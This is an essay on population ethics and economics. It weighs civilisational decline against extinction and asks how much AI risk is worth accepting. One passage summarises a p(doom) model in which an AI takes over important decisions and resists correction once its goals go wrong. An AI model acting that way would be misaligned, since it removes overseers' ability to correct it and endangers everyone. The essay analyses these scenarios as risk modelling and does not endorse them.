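Building AI is better than not building it by 206 billion points on the total view, but worse by 4 billion on presentism. Someone with 98% credence in presentism and 2% in the total view should therefore build AI, by a narrow margin. In a similar example from Greaves and Ord, a credence of about 1% in the total view is enough to justify a small sacrifice by the present generation that slightly lowers the risk of extinction.

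The total view tends to determine the result of such calculations because its stakes grow in proportion to the number of future people. If both futures had ten times as many people, with lives still worth 6 and 10, the stakes for future people would be ten times as large on the total view and still zero on presentism. On the average view, with past lives worth 3, decline's advantage over extinction would grow from 0.6 to about 2.1, but it could never exceed 3 however many people were born.

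Strictly speaking, a mixture of the total view and critical-level views prevails. Greaves and Ord show that splitting credence between critical-level views is equivalent to holding a single one with the average level, weighted by credence, where the total view counts as a level of 0. Someone with 20% credence in the total view and 80% in a critical level of 8 should therefore act as if the level were 6.4. A declining civilisation with lives at welfare level 6 is then slightly worse than extinction, and the more people it contains, the worse it is. Mogensen adds that he knows of no plausible critical-level view with a level below zero, so any credence in a positive level raises the average above zero.

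The 2% threshold depends on measuring both theories in the common unit. If we instead rescale each theory so that flourishing is worth 1 and extinction 0, building AI is better by about 0.2 on the total view and worse by 0.1 on presentism, so the threshold for credence in the total view rises to about one-third. If we rescale each theory so that the difference between building and not building AI is the same size on both, the threshold is one-half. Someone with 30% credence in the total view and 70% in presentism should build AI if we use the common unit, but not if we use either rescaling.

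The common unit seems the most natural choice for these two theories, since it uses something they agree about. A common unit is much harder to find for the total and average views, because a point of total welfare and a point of average welfare are different things. Greaves and Ord also leave out theories on which some outcomes can't be compared, so a believer in greedy neutrality can't use their results to decide what to do.

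Other people will object to the method if it lets a theory they consider almost certainly false decide what they do. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with this objection. They compare the extreme cases to a mugger who promises an unlimited reward for your wallet, where even the tiniest chance that he is telling the truth would seem to justify handing it over. But they think a credence of at least 1% in the total view is reasonable even for people who dislike it, and people sensibly insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that.

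## Does it matter in itself that a civilisation is going down?

Two hypothetical histories each have three generations of equal size. In the rising history, a typical life scores 1 in the first generation, 5 in the second and 10 in the third. In the falling history, the scores are 10, 5 and 1. Both add up to 16, so the total view ranks them equally. The average, critical-level and variable-value views do too, because their formulas don't include the order in which people live.

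Many people would still prefer the rising history. Some may be imagining a fourth generation, which would presumably do very well in the rising history and be miserable or dead in the falling one. Others may be thinking of parents who watch their children do worse, although the scores are already supposed to include that distress. Even if both histories end after three generations and the scores leave nothing out, some preference for the rising one probably remains.

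That preference doesn't determine how decline compares with extinction. If the first generation already lives at 10, the rising history is no longer possible. Either later generations live at 5 and then 1, or there are no later generations. The lives at 5 and 1 are good for the people who live them, so on the total view it is better for history to continue. Someone can think the falling history is much worse than the rising one and still much better than stopping after the first generation. To value decline at zero, they would also have to believe that the downward direction cancels everything good in the later lives.

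### Does a society's history work like a life?

The best-known argument that the order of good and bad times matters is about a single person. Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991) compares someone who has a deprived childhood and a peaceful retirement with someone who has a blissful childhood and a miserable old age. Even if the two lives' good and bad moments match exactly, he thinks most people would judge the first life better for the person living it.

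Velleman thinks the connections between events make the difference, not that later years simply count for more. A politician who knew nothing else about his life would probably not care whether ten years of success came in his thirties or his fifties. But winning an election after years of toil rewards the toil, while winning the lottery makes it superfluous, even if both leave him equally well off from then on. Ten bad years of marriage are wasted if they end in divorce, but can be the foundation of later happiness if the couple stay together. No weighted sum of moments can capture this. Some turns for the worse may spoil a life so badly that no amount of extra happiness at other times makes up for them.

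If the same held for societies, a decline could spoil a society's history as a wretched old age spoils a life. It could also be the hard period before a recovery, especially if people learned from what had gone wrong. The chance of recovery would then affect *D* in two ways, because a recovery would add good lives and make the bad centuries detract less from the history as a whole.

But Velleman's discussion of animals makes it doubtful that the argument extends to societies. He assumes that a cow can't think of itself as lasting through time, and so can't care whether its life is getting better or worse. He concludes that good and bad things happen to a cow at particular moments, but don't add up to a better or worse life for it. A society has no mind at all, and though its members can think about its history, none of them lives through the fall from 10 to 1. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns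 (2024) observes that philosophers often seem to treat humanity as a corporate entity, independent of the people who make it up. People who talk of a civilisation's old age treat the civilisation in much the same way.

A defender could reply that a rising history is better without being better *for* anyone. Velleman mentions a possible value of this kind, since some people think a fairer distribution can improve a society without increasing the total benefit to its members. This position is coherent, but the comparison of two lives no longer supports it, because that comparison was about what is good for the person living the life. If people in a declining society are sad about its direction, their sadness already lowers their own welfare, and subtracting something more for it would count it twice.

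### Projects that need successors

Decline might instead harm people by taking away the point of what they do. In his 2012 lectures *The Afterlife*, Scheffler asks us to imagine living a normal lifespan while knowing that everyone else will die thirty days after we do. He thinks we would lose interest in many activities, including cancer research and having children, but least of all in seeking comfort and pleasure. People willingly work on cures they don't expect to live to see, so the prospect of their own death evidently doesn't put them off. Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, other people's survival matters more to us than our own.

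The deaths of friends and family complicate that example. His second scenario, borrowed from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, avoids this problem because people have become infertile, so no more children are born but nobody has to die early. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) describe how the characters lose interest even in food, sex, art and nature. Scheffler conjectures that real people would react similarly.

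A novelist's guess is weak evidence about psychology, and several philosophers doubt the conjecture. In *Human extinction and the value of our efforts*, Trisel (2004) thinks it greatly exaggerated to say our lives would be pointless without future generations, and recommends judging our efforts by more reasonable standards. Gray (2017) argues in *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling* that value and meaning might survive in both scenarios.

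Even if Scheffler is right, a declining society still has successors. Someone who discovers a cancer drug today could help patients in 2300, if people can still make it. Scheffler also thinks we take comfort in traditions and communities that will outlast us, because they make the future seem less like "a gathering of strangers". If the Amish replaced everyone else, many of those traditions would disappear. So decline would take away some of what Scheffler thinks we need from the future, but not all of it, as extinction would.

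However, people lose heart only if they expect the end. A sudden plague or AI catastrophe might give them no time to become demoralised, whereas a population shrinking towards extinction could spend generations as demoralised as the characters in James's novel. That would be a reason to lower *D* for declines that people know will end in extinction, but not for declines they expect to level off or reverse.

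People who lived after earlier collapses don't seem to have found life pointless. The monk Bede lived in northern England around 700, when his monastery's founder had to fetch masons from Gaul to build a stone church in the Roman manner. Bede spent his life on scholarship and clearly thought it worthwhile. But he was unusually well educated and expected a personal afterlife, so he is a poor guide to how a secular office worker would cope with decline.

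### What would survive a decline, and what would be lost

Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, holds that humanity has *final value*, meaning that it is valuable as an end and not merely as a means. A poor, shrinking society would preserve that value too, so final value is mainly a reason to prefer decline to extinction.

The result is different if the thing worth preserving is a particular civilisation. Mogensen discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist even when we could replace them with something better. Someone who felt this way about modern science or liberal democracy would regard their disappearance as a loss, however happy the Amish were afterwards. But Cohen applied the idea only to things that are valuable on the whole and excluded unjust social arrangements, so it wouldn't protect everything about the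 present.

Other philosophers care more about where civilisation is going than about preserving what it has. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) develops Jonathan Bennett's remark that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, partly because some of its long-term endeavours aren't complete. Knutzen's main example is science. He objects that Scheffler's account gives no value to progress as such, so on that account each generation might as well want culture to stand still. He also thinks that finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason to keep the human story going. He thinks feeding everyone may be more important, but that it is only something we must do if the story continues.

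Decline is bad by Knutzen's standard because a society that permanently stops doing science leaves the work unfinished, just as an extinct one does. But people in a declining society might start doing science again.

*Perfectionism*, the view that excellence in art, science and similar pursuits is good in itself, can be even harsher on decline. Mogensen reports Thomas Hurka's argument that it is better to average excellence than to add it up. Francis Ford Coppola's career as a film director would arguably have been a greater achievement if he had retired to make wine in 1980, after *Apocalypse Now*. By the same reasoning, humanity might do better to stop at its peak than to carry on with lesser work, and *D* could then be negative even if every life in the decline was good.

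The comparison with Coppola is incomplete because a director who retires can go on enjoying life, while the people who would have lived in a decline never get to live. Whether a decline lowers the average achievement per person also depends on whose achievements are counted. Most of the 120 billion people born so far never learned to read, so a declining society with schools and libraries might well raise the average. It would lower the average only if its people developed their abilities less than earlier people did, or if we compared them only with a few outstanding generations.

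Some philosophers also think we owe it to past generations to keep humanity going. Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that deliberately causing extinction would wrong the people who sacrificed life, limb and livelihood for posterity, because it would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. Decline would waste some of their efforts too, but many would still do good. For example, even a poor society would still benefit from the eradication of smallpox. This duty is also a reason to avoid an AI catastrophe, so it doesn't clearly favour building AI to prevent decline.

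Humanity will presumably die out eventually, whatever anyone does. In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) argues that, from an impersonal point of view, it doesn't matter when. According to Cholbi, Lenman thinks human extinction is bad only from a "generation-centered perspective", such as that of living people who want successors. If Lenman is right, bringing extinction closer doesn't make a decline worse, and delaying extinction doesn't in itself make a decline better than immediate extinction. His argument therefore removes one reason for giving *D* a high value. Anyone who accepts the total view will disagree with him, because later extinction allows more good lives.

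### What is so bad about the fall of civilisation?

*Considerations on Cultural Drift* asks almost exactly this question. The author's first reaction to Hanson's forecast of a takeover by insular religious groups, which they called perhaps embarrassing, was that it didn't sound so bad. It was "positively relaxing" compared with a one-in-six chance that everyone dies this century. The author also noted that many of their most open-minded friends were recently descended from insular, fertile groups, and that by some counts about a tenth of Americans descend from the Mayflower Puritans. So the great-grandchildren of a closed community may be quite open.

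The essay's answer is that anyone who values something about modern civilisation has "some interest" in keeping it going. Examples include truth-seeking, wealth, personal autonomy, liberal norms about sex and gender, and norms against hitting children. People might also want the future to contain their own descendants and not only those of the Amish or the Haredim. Hanson worries most about truth-seeking, but the author suspects it is useful enough that people will keep it. The author also suggests that something like monasteries could protect it through a dark age.

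These are good reasons to prefer a flourishing future to a declining one, but they have little to do with decline itself. A society that had always been poor and illiberal would lack the same things. Some of them are already part of welfare, since children whose parents hit them have worse lives. The wish for one's own descendants is a reason for particular people, and it can't lower *D* much, because the Amish would have descendants too. Extinction would destroy everything on the author's list and the Amish as well. So the answer doesn't undermine the author's first reaction, that the fall of civilisation is much less bad than extinction.

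### How far could these arguments lower the value of decline?

The next table starts from the total view's figures for the declining and flourishing futures and adds other values to them. The amounts are invented, and extinction stays at 0.

| What counts besides welfare | Decline (billions of points) | Flourishing (billions of points) | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 180 | 1,000 | 0.18 |
| Humanity's survival, worth 500 in both futures | 680 | 1,500 | 0.45 |
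| Scientific progress, worth 500 and absent in decline | 180 | 1,500 | 0.12 |
| The fall itself, worth −100 | 80 | 1,000 | 0.08 |
| The fall itself, worth −180 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

Frick's final value raises *D*, provided humanity survives about as long in decline as it would if it flourished. If survival were worth more than 1,050 billion points, *D* would be above 0.6, the break-even value used earlier for Alexander's figures, and not building AI would be better.

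A bonus that large would also make a miserable future far better than extinction. If 30 billion people had lives at −5, their welfare would total −150 billion, and the bonus would far outweigh it. Fanciullo (2024) argues in *Why prevent human extinction?* that views which add a value of humanity to the value of people's welfare can't plausibly resolve conflicts between the two. Mogensen suggests a way to avoid this conflict. If the future held so much suffering that the total view favoured extinction, humanity probably wouldn't be valuable on the whole, and Cohen's reason for preserving it would no longer apply. The bonus would then have to shrink as lives got worse.

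The unfinished business Knutzen describes lowers *D*, but not to zero, because a future without scientific progress still contains 180 billion points of welfare, however much that progress is worth. *D* would be zero only for someone who thought that nothing but progress mattered and that people in decline would never make any.

Otherwise, the fall itself has to be bad enough to cancel the welfare of 30 billion people living at 6. If the decline levelled off and another 30 billion people lived at 6 afterwards, the fall would have to be twice as bad, although civilisation had fallen no further. It is hard to see why more people living good lives afterwards should make the same fall worse.

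A more plausible reason for a value near zero is the kind of society that decline might produce. In a paper announced by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton objects that utilitarians can't explain why losing a utopian future would be terrible but losing a dystopian one would not, since the dystopia might contain more total happiness. Someone who agrees that losing a dystopia would not be terrible could place little value on a decline into worldwide tyranny, even if most people's lives were slightly good. It would be much harder to place so little value on a world that had become like Japan with fewer people.

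## Does a vast possible future make the value of decline negligible?

Someone can accept that people in a declining society would have good lives, count each of those lives in full, and still put *D* close to zero if they believe a good future could contain enormously more people. The flourishing future in the earlier examples had 100 billion lives, but many longtermists think a good future could have far more.

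In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. If an average star could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could be alive at once. He gets a much larger number for minds that run on computers. A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perhaps perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain needs 10¹⁷ or fewer, so each star could support about 10²⁵ minds.

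Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) adds a more cautious estimate that doesn't depend on space travel or minds on computers. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ more lives.

In Geruso and Spears's projections, about 30 billion people are still to be born, which is three millionths of the 10¹⁶ lives in the vast future. If their lives score 6 and lives in the vast future score 10, *D* is 0.0000018 of the value of the vast future. It was 0.18 when flourishing meant 100 billion lives. Raising the score for lives in decline to 9 would only increase *D* to 0.0000027.

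### Decline as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom's 2013 paper divides existential catastrophes into four classes. In one, *permanent stagnation*, humanity survives but never comes close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly achieve. This class includes collapses from which humanity never recovers, so it covers permanent decline as well as stagnation in the narrower sense used here. Bostrom considers it "of comparable seriousness" to extinction.

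Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is shorter than the forum essay's version of his definition. *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, a forum post about this wording, quotes Ord explaining that he doesn't mean only humans count. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) lists extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia as ways to lose that potential, none of which includes a decline that later reverses.

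Bostrom's rule of thumb, *maxipok*, is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Anyone who follows it can compare Alexander's 20% and 50% directly, provided that every decline counted in the 50% is permanent. Giving extinction and decline the same value is then a good approximation.

### What decides the choice if decline is worth almost nothing

If *D* is roughly 0, building AI is better whenever (1 − p)G is larger than (1 − e − d)F. The answer then depends mostly on whether a civilisation without AI could also reach the vast future.

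If civilisation could never reach a vast future without advanced AI, the total view could favour building it whatever life in a decline is worth. For example, a future without AI might contain 100 billion lives, and one with AI 10¹⁶ equally good lives. The first would then have a hundred-thousandth of the value of the second. Even if civilisation were certain to flourish without AI, the total view would favour building it unless the chance of catastrophe were above 99.999%.

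If civilisation could instead reach the vast future later, a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the potential lives, because galaxies last for billions of years. Bostrom calculates that each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives, but he concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. At that rate, a 50-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than five millionths of a percentage point. Ord adds in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that whether faster progress is good depends on whether it also brings humanity's end forward.

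*F* is then almost equal to *G*, and building AI is better if *p* is smaller than *e* + *d*. Using Alexander's 2023 figures, *p* is 20% and *e* + *d* is 50%, so this condition is met.

That result changes if civilisation might recover from its decline. Let *r* be the probability that it recovers and goes on to the vast future. If it doesn't recover, it has only the 30 billion lives, so:

D = rG + (1 − r) × 0.0000018G

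The second term is too small to matter, so *D* is approximately *rG*. A 10% chance of recovery makes *D* more than 50,000 times as large as it would be with no chance of recovery.

With all 50 of Alexander's percentage points on decline, and *F* equal to *G*, the break-even value was 0.6, so not building AI is better if recovery is more than 60% likely. With 40 points on decline and 10 on extinction, the threshold is 75%. Both thresholds fall within the range of 50% to 95% given earlier for recovery at some time before extinction. *D* can therefore still decide the choice, but only because it depends on the chance of recovery. It makes no visible difference whether people's lives in the meantime are rated 2 or 8.

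A decline with a 60% chance of recovery removes about 40% of the future's expected value but doesn't destroy humanity's potential. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether an existential catastrophe should be defined by the destruction of potential or by the loss of expected value. The choice about AI depends on expected value, so a decline can matter a great deal without being an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition.

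Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that a decline would be permanent. He thinks that, over a long enough time, technology is likely either to advance to maturity or to fall so far that humanity may die out. An endless cycle of collapses would need a cause that was always strong enough to destroy global civilisation but never strong enough to kill everyone. That cause would also have to keep recurring even though people tried to learn from previous collapses. If he is right, very few declines last for a billion years, and *D* depends on how many end in recovery rather than extinction.

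A civilisation that recovers from a decline, or never declines, may still have to build advanced AI to reach the vast future, and so face the risk of an AI catastrophe then. If that later risk is also 20%, not building AI now can't be better on these figures, because it adds the danger of a decline without reducing the risk from AI. If people have learned enough to reduce the later risk to 10%, not building now is better when recovery is more than 78% likely.

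### Does a vast future need advanced AI?

The 2025 forum essay that put a future without AI at a billionth of the possible value assumes that people without AI could never advance much further than we have. Its author argues that AI could speed up scientific projects that would otherwise take millennia. The author also thinks that protection against engineered diseases, asteroids and ecological collapse may require better prediction and coordination than people can manage alone, and that settling other planets would almost certainly require autonomous, intelligent agents. The author considers the vast future "practically infeasible" without AI, but doesn't claim that AI is strictly necessary for a prosperous one.

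The point about speed does little to support this conclusion. In the essay's scenario, humanity survives for another 100,000 years, which is long enough for projects that take millennia. If reaching the stars took 5,000 years instead of 50, and the future could last a billion years, the delay would take up about 0.0005% of that future.

The argument about natural dangers is also weaker than it looks. Humans have survived supervolcanoes and asteroids for hundreds of thousands of years, and Bostrom infers that they are very unlikely to drive us extinct in any given century. In 2022, without advanced AI, NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. Engineered diseases are a more serious problem because we have no such record of surviving them.

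People are already autonomous, intelligent agents. Machines would be far better suited than people to journeys lasting centuries, but the estimate of 10¹⁶ lives doesn't depend on anyone leaving Earth.

The author's case is much stronger with Bostrom's largest numbers. Bostrom gives 10³⁴ years as a lower bound for biological human life in the reachable universe, and 10⁵⁴ years for minds run on computers. A civilisation that could create such minds would have advanced AI or something very like it. If those minds' lives count as much as ours, a future in which ordinary humans settle every galaxy they can reach has only 10⁻²⁰ of the possible value. *F* would then be negligible for the same reason as *D*, however well people managed without AI.

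Treating "never" as certain is also a problem. To give *F* a billionth of the value of *G*, someone has to think that a world without advanced AI today has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of ever reaching the vast future. But people might find another route, or build AI in 500 years. In the essay's scenario, nobody builds it for 100,000 years, about twenty times as long as writing has existed. For that to happen, some government would have to enforce a ban the whole time, or people would have to remain unable to build AI.

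A 5% chance of reaching the vast future without building AI now would make *F* 0.05 of *G*, 50 million times the essay's figure. The total view would still favour building AI at any risk below 95%, even if there were no chance of extinction or decline without it. With Alexander's 20% risk, the chance of reaching the vast future without building AI now would have to be above 80% for the total view to favour not building it. So the essay greatly overstates how hopeless a future without AI would be, but someone can reject its figure and still accept its conclusion.

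### How long a future lasts

All these large numbers depend on humanity surviving for a very long time. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such estimates leave out the risks humanity would face in every later century. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving a billion years (ten million centuries), humanity would need to keep its average extinction risk below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

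Thorstad recalculates the expected number of lives, assuming the risk stays constant. The table uses his figures for a world with ten billion lives per century, and the last column compares them with Geruso and Spears's 30 billion. In the riskiest case, the 30 billion is lowered to 20 billion because some of those people would never be born.

| Extinction risk per century | Expected lives if the population holds steady | Lives in decline as a share of these |
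|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 billion | 50% |
| 1% | 1 trillion | 3% |
| 0.1% | 10 trillion | 0.3% |

Even 0.3% is a thousand times the original figure of three in a million. But if lives in decline are 60% as good as flourishing ones, *D* is 0.3 in the riskiest case, below the break-even value of 0.6. With Thorstad's correction, the value of decline is no longer negligible, but it is still too small to change the choice on Alexander's figures.

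The correction also depends on the risk staying constant. Thorstad notes that longtermists can avoid the correction by accepting the *time of perils* hypothesis, on which the risk is high now but will soon become very low and stay there. Bostrom gives some reasons to expect this once technology is mature. Space colonies could survive a disaster on one planet, fewer dangerous inventions would remain to be discovered, and superintelligent advisers could help people anticipate dangers. If good AI reduced the risk from 1% to one in a million per century, and nothing else could, *G* would be about 10,000 times *F*.

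Thorstad doubts that people would keep the risk so low for so long. A single century with a 10% risk is as dangerous as about 100,000 centuries at one in a million. This is a good reason to think a vast future unlikely, but even a small chance of one can greatly raise the expected number of lives. Someone who is 99% sure that a flourishing future holds a trillion lives, and gives a 1% chance to 10¹⁶, should expect about 100 trillion. Thirty billion is 0.03% of that.

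His other main objection is that the figure of 10¹⁶ is based on how many people Earth could support, while people in rich countries already have far fewer children than they could feed. If a flourishing society kept the fertility rate in Geruso and Spears's main example, it too would have only about 30 billion lives to come. With the same number of lives in both futures, *D* would depend on quality alone and rise to 0.6, the break-even value.

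Thorstad suggests that digital minds could avoid this limit if people programmed them to value expansion. Much of the case for a vast future therefore depends on such minds, because they account for the largest numbers and provide a reason to think anyone would reach them.

### A smaller population that stops shrinking

The 30 billion figure is small because the population in Geruso and Spears's model never stops shrinking. But a small, poor society need not be heading for extinction. If humanity fell to 100 million people and then held steady for a billion years, another 10¹⁵ people would live, a tenth of Bostrom's cautious estimate. If their lives were 60% as good, *D* would be 0.06, more than 30,000 times the original figure. On Geruso and Spears's main projection, the population would reach 100 million around 2800. Even if fertility returned to replacement only then, and rose no higher,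 most of the value of the decline would still lie ahead.

This distinction matters for interpreting *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023). Alexandrie and Eden use three economic models of how many children people have to examine Parfit's assumption that a population would recover from any catastrophe short of extinction.

In the oldest model, from Thomas Malthus, natural resources limit the population. After a catastrophe each survivor has more land, so people get richer and have more children until the population recovers. In a second model, social norms determine family size, and a population that loses half its people stays at half of what it would otherwise have been. In a third, from the economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro, a shortage of workers raises wages, which helps parents afford children but also increases the income they give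 up when they take time off work to raise them. With standard parameter values, Alexandrie and Eden find that the effect of this lost income is stronger after large population losses. A catastrophe that kills more than about 13% of people then reduces the long-run population by an even larger percentage.

A war that killed half the people and destroyed half the machines and buildings would leave each survivor with as much capital as before. Wages would stay the same and, in the Becker and Barro model, so would family sizes, so the population would be permanently 50% lower. Alexandrie and Eden conclude that preventing such a war could be as cost-effective as preventing extinction, because each event would reduce the number of future lives by the same percentage as the number of present lives. They assume that governments, which care mainly about people alive now, already divide their spending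 so that the last dollar spent on each risk does equal good.

Their result undermines the idea that civilisation will automatically recover, but it doesn't follow that a civilisation that fails to recover is worth almost nothing. If the population would otherwise have held steady, permanently losing half of it still leaves half of the future lives. The three-in-a-million ratio comes from a different case, in which the fertility rate keeps each generation smaller than the last.

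Alexandrie and Eden accept that the Malthusian model fits modern fertility badly. They add that resource limits might matter again in a distant future where machine labour grows rapidly, and that such scenarios could dominate an expected value calculation because they contain so many lives. Even a small chance of a Malthusian future can therefore restore most of the argument they criticise.

### Limits on value and distrust of small chances

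A vast possible future matters much less if there is a limit to how good more lives can make the world. If we apply the variable-value factor n / (n + 100), with n in billions, to future lives alone and treat them all as equally good, thirty billion lives are worth 0.23 and 10¹⁶ are worth almost exactly 1. If value levels off sooner, with 10 in place of 100, thirty billion lives are worth 0.75, and not building AI is better on the most favourable split of Alexander's figures. If value levels off much later, with 10,000, thirty billion lives are worth only 0.003.

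No obvious fact determines where value should level off. If the badness of suffering had a similar limit, then once enough people were miserable, adding billions of miserable lives would make the world hardly any worse.

Bostrom replies that his conclusion holds as long as some significant part of what is good keeps growing with the number of people. Suppose the limited part can never exceed a trillion points, and another part adds 1% of everyone's welfare without limit. With 10¹⁶ lives at 10 points each, the second part is worth 10¹⁵ points, a thousand times the maximum of the first, so *D* is again tiny.

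Another response is to distrust calculations in which a small chance of a huge benefit outweighs everything else. Alexandrie and Eden, for example, estimate that $45,000 could save a life with malaria nets and provide that person with an average share of the world's capital. If each person added now made all future populations proportionally larger, and the future held 10²⁴ lives, spending $100 this way would add 275 billion lives, over a thousand times an earlier estimate for spending on biosecurity. They warn readers not to take such figures literally. Anyone who used a vast future to justify building AI would have to explain why the same calculation didn't make malaria nets even more urgent.

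Some philosophers would ignore probabilities that are small enough. This matters when AI is extremely dangerous. If *p* were 99.99%, and *F* were a hundred-thousandth of *G*, then on the total view we should build AI for a one-in-ten-thousand chance of the vast future, although doing so would almost certainly kill everyone alive. Someone who ignored chances below one in a thousand could refuse. But they would need a reason for putting the cut-off there, and their answer could depend on how finely they described the outcomes, because an outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance can be divided into ten outcomes that each have a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

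Ignoring small probabilities doesn't help much against Alexander's version, where the chance that AI goes well is 80%. Even if only one in a hundred of those good outcomes led to 10¹⁶ lives, the overall chance would be 0.8%, eight times the one-in-a-thousand cut-off.

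## How much AI risk is worth accepting if the alternative is decline?

Many people who hope for advanced AI want higher incomes and cures for the diseases that will otherwise kill them and their families, and aren't thinking of 10¹⁶ future lives. Three papers calculate how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for benefits like these, and their answers range from almost none to 97%. All three assume that without AI, life goes on at least as well as it does now.

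### Faster growth and the worth of a year of life

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a planner who chooses how long to run an advanced AI, aiming to maximise everyone's expected welfare. Each year of running the AI raises consumption per person by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones says the 1% is made up. Once the planner stops the AI, consumption stays permanently at the level it has reached. This model is separate from Jones's model of a shrinking population.

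Whether another year of AI is worthwhile depends on how much a year of life is worth. Jones divides $10 million, a common estimate of the value of saving a 40-year-old, by 40 remaining years to get $250,000 a year, about six times what an average American consumes annually. A 1% chance of losing this is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, while another year of AI adds 10%, so the planner should go on. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and the planner should stop when it is worth ten.

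How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard formula for welfare per year:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

Here *c* is consumption, measured so that today's American average is 1. Being dead has a welfare of 0, and the constant *ū* is set so that a year of life today is worth six years' consumption. The parameter γ measures how sharply the returns to consumption diminish. If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same welfare. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

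| γ | Consumption when the planner stops | Years of running the AI | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

The answers differ so much because welfare has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, welfare is 6 today and could never exceed 7, no matter how rich people became. Even unlimited wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven risk if the alternative was to stay at today's level for ever. With logarithmic utility there is no ceiling, so a large enough gain could justify any risk short of certain death.

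The answers also depend on the made-up 1% annual risk of extinction. If the risk were 2%, each year of AI would bring a loss of 12% of consumption for a gain of 10%, and the planner should never start under any of the three values of γ.

Jones then makes the world without AI better. In his second model, consumption grows by 2% a year for ever if people don't adopt AI, and by 10% if they do. All the extinction risk comes at the moment of adoption, and welfare counts for 2% less each year. The largest acceptable risk is 35% when γ is almost 1, 4.9% when it is 2 and 1.9% when it is 3. If AI brought infinite consumption immediately, those figures would rise to 93%, 7.1% and 2.6%.

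He also points out that poor people should be more willing than rich ones to gamble on AI, because extra consumption is worth more to them. The same reasoning applies to a society that has become poor. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as an average American today has a welfare of 5 out of a possible 7. If the alternative were to stay that poor, unlimited wealth would justify a risk of 29%, twice the limit for someone at today's level.

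### Where a life stops being worth living

In Jones's models, AI either kills everyone at once or makes them richer. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider more possibilities. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI leads to disaster.) They ask whether an AI that does all valuable work better than people will arrive, and whether it will take over the most important decisions. If it does, its goals might conflict with human flourishing from the start. If they seem fine at first, the AI might resist correction when they turn out to be wrong. If each of these four events has a probability of 50%, the chance of disaster is 19%.

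| Scenario | What happens to people | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No AI takeover | Consumption grows 1.75% a year for ever | Positive, with no extinction risk |
| AI takes over with good goals and accepts correction | Consumption might grow 30% a year for ever | Highest |
| AI has bad goals from the start | Everyone dies at once | 0 |
| AI's goals go wrong later and it resists correction | Fast growth, then extinction | Positive until the extinction |
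| Fast growth steadily raises the risk of extinction | Fast growth for as long as people survive | Each year weighted by the chance of surviving to it |
| People survive in a drastically worse state | They lose control of their future for good | No value of its own |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a γ of 1.5. With a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year under a well-behaved AI, they conclude that people should build AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If AI were certain to cause extinction, building it would be worthwhile only if extinction were at least 196 years away. The maximum acceptable immediate risk is 45% with logarithmic utility and about 0.001% with a γ of 2.

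With the same γ of 2, Jones accepts a 4.9% risk, more than 4,000 times as much as Growiec and Prettner. The two papers use different growth and discount rates, but most of the gap comes from where they set the neutral level, the consumption at which life is worth nothing. Growiec and Prettner set it at the minimum needed to survive, and their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For someone who consumes $47,000 a year, the minimum would be one dollar a year, which is too little to live on.

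With γ at 1.5, people today would already have 99.5% of the highest possible welfare, so AI could add only 0.5%. A year of life would be worth about 430 years' consumption instead of six. If we keep all their other figures but value a year of life as Jones does, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. So their 0.28% is a very poor guide to how much risk to accept.

Jones's formula can have the opposite problem. With γ at 2, it implies that life is worth nothing for someone who consumes about $5,700 a year. That level rises to about $11,000 with γ at 3 and falls to about $100 with logarithmic utility. Most people in the world consume less than $11,000 a year, yet Afghanistan was the only country whose average on Gallup's ladder fell below a neutral level of 2.8. The parameter γ is meant to describe how people value extra money, but it also determines whether the formula ranks a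 poor society above an empty world.

Growiec and Prettner include survival in a drastically worse state among existential risks, but leave it out of their welfare calculations. Suppose an AI with bad goals took over and left everyone alive on a tenth of today's consumption forever. By their formula, those people would still have 98.5% of the highest possible welfare, and the acceptable risk of such a takeover would be about 20%. Both figures are surely too high, because consumption doesn't capture what it is like to lose all control over one's future. But counting the survivors as dead repeats the mistake of treating decline as extinction.

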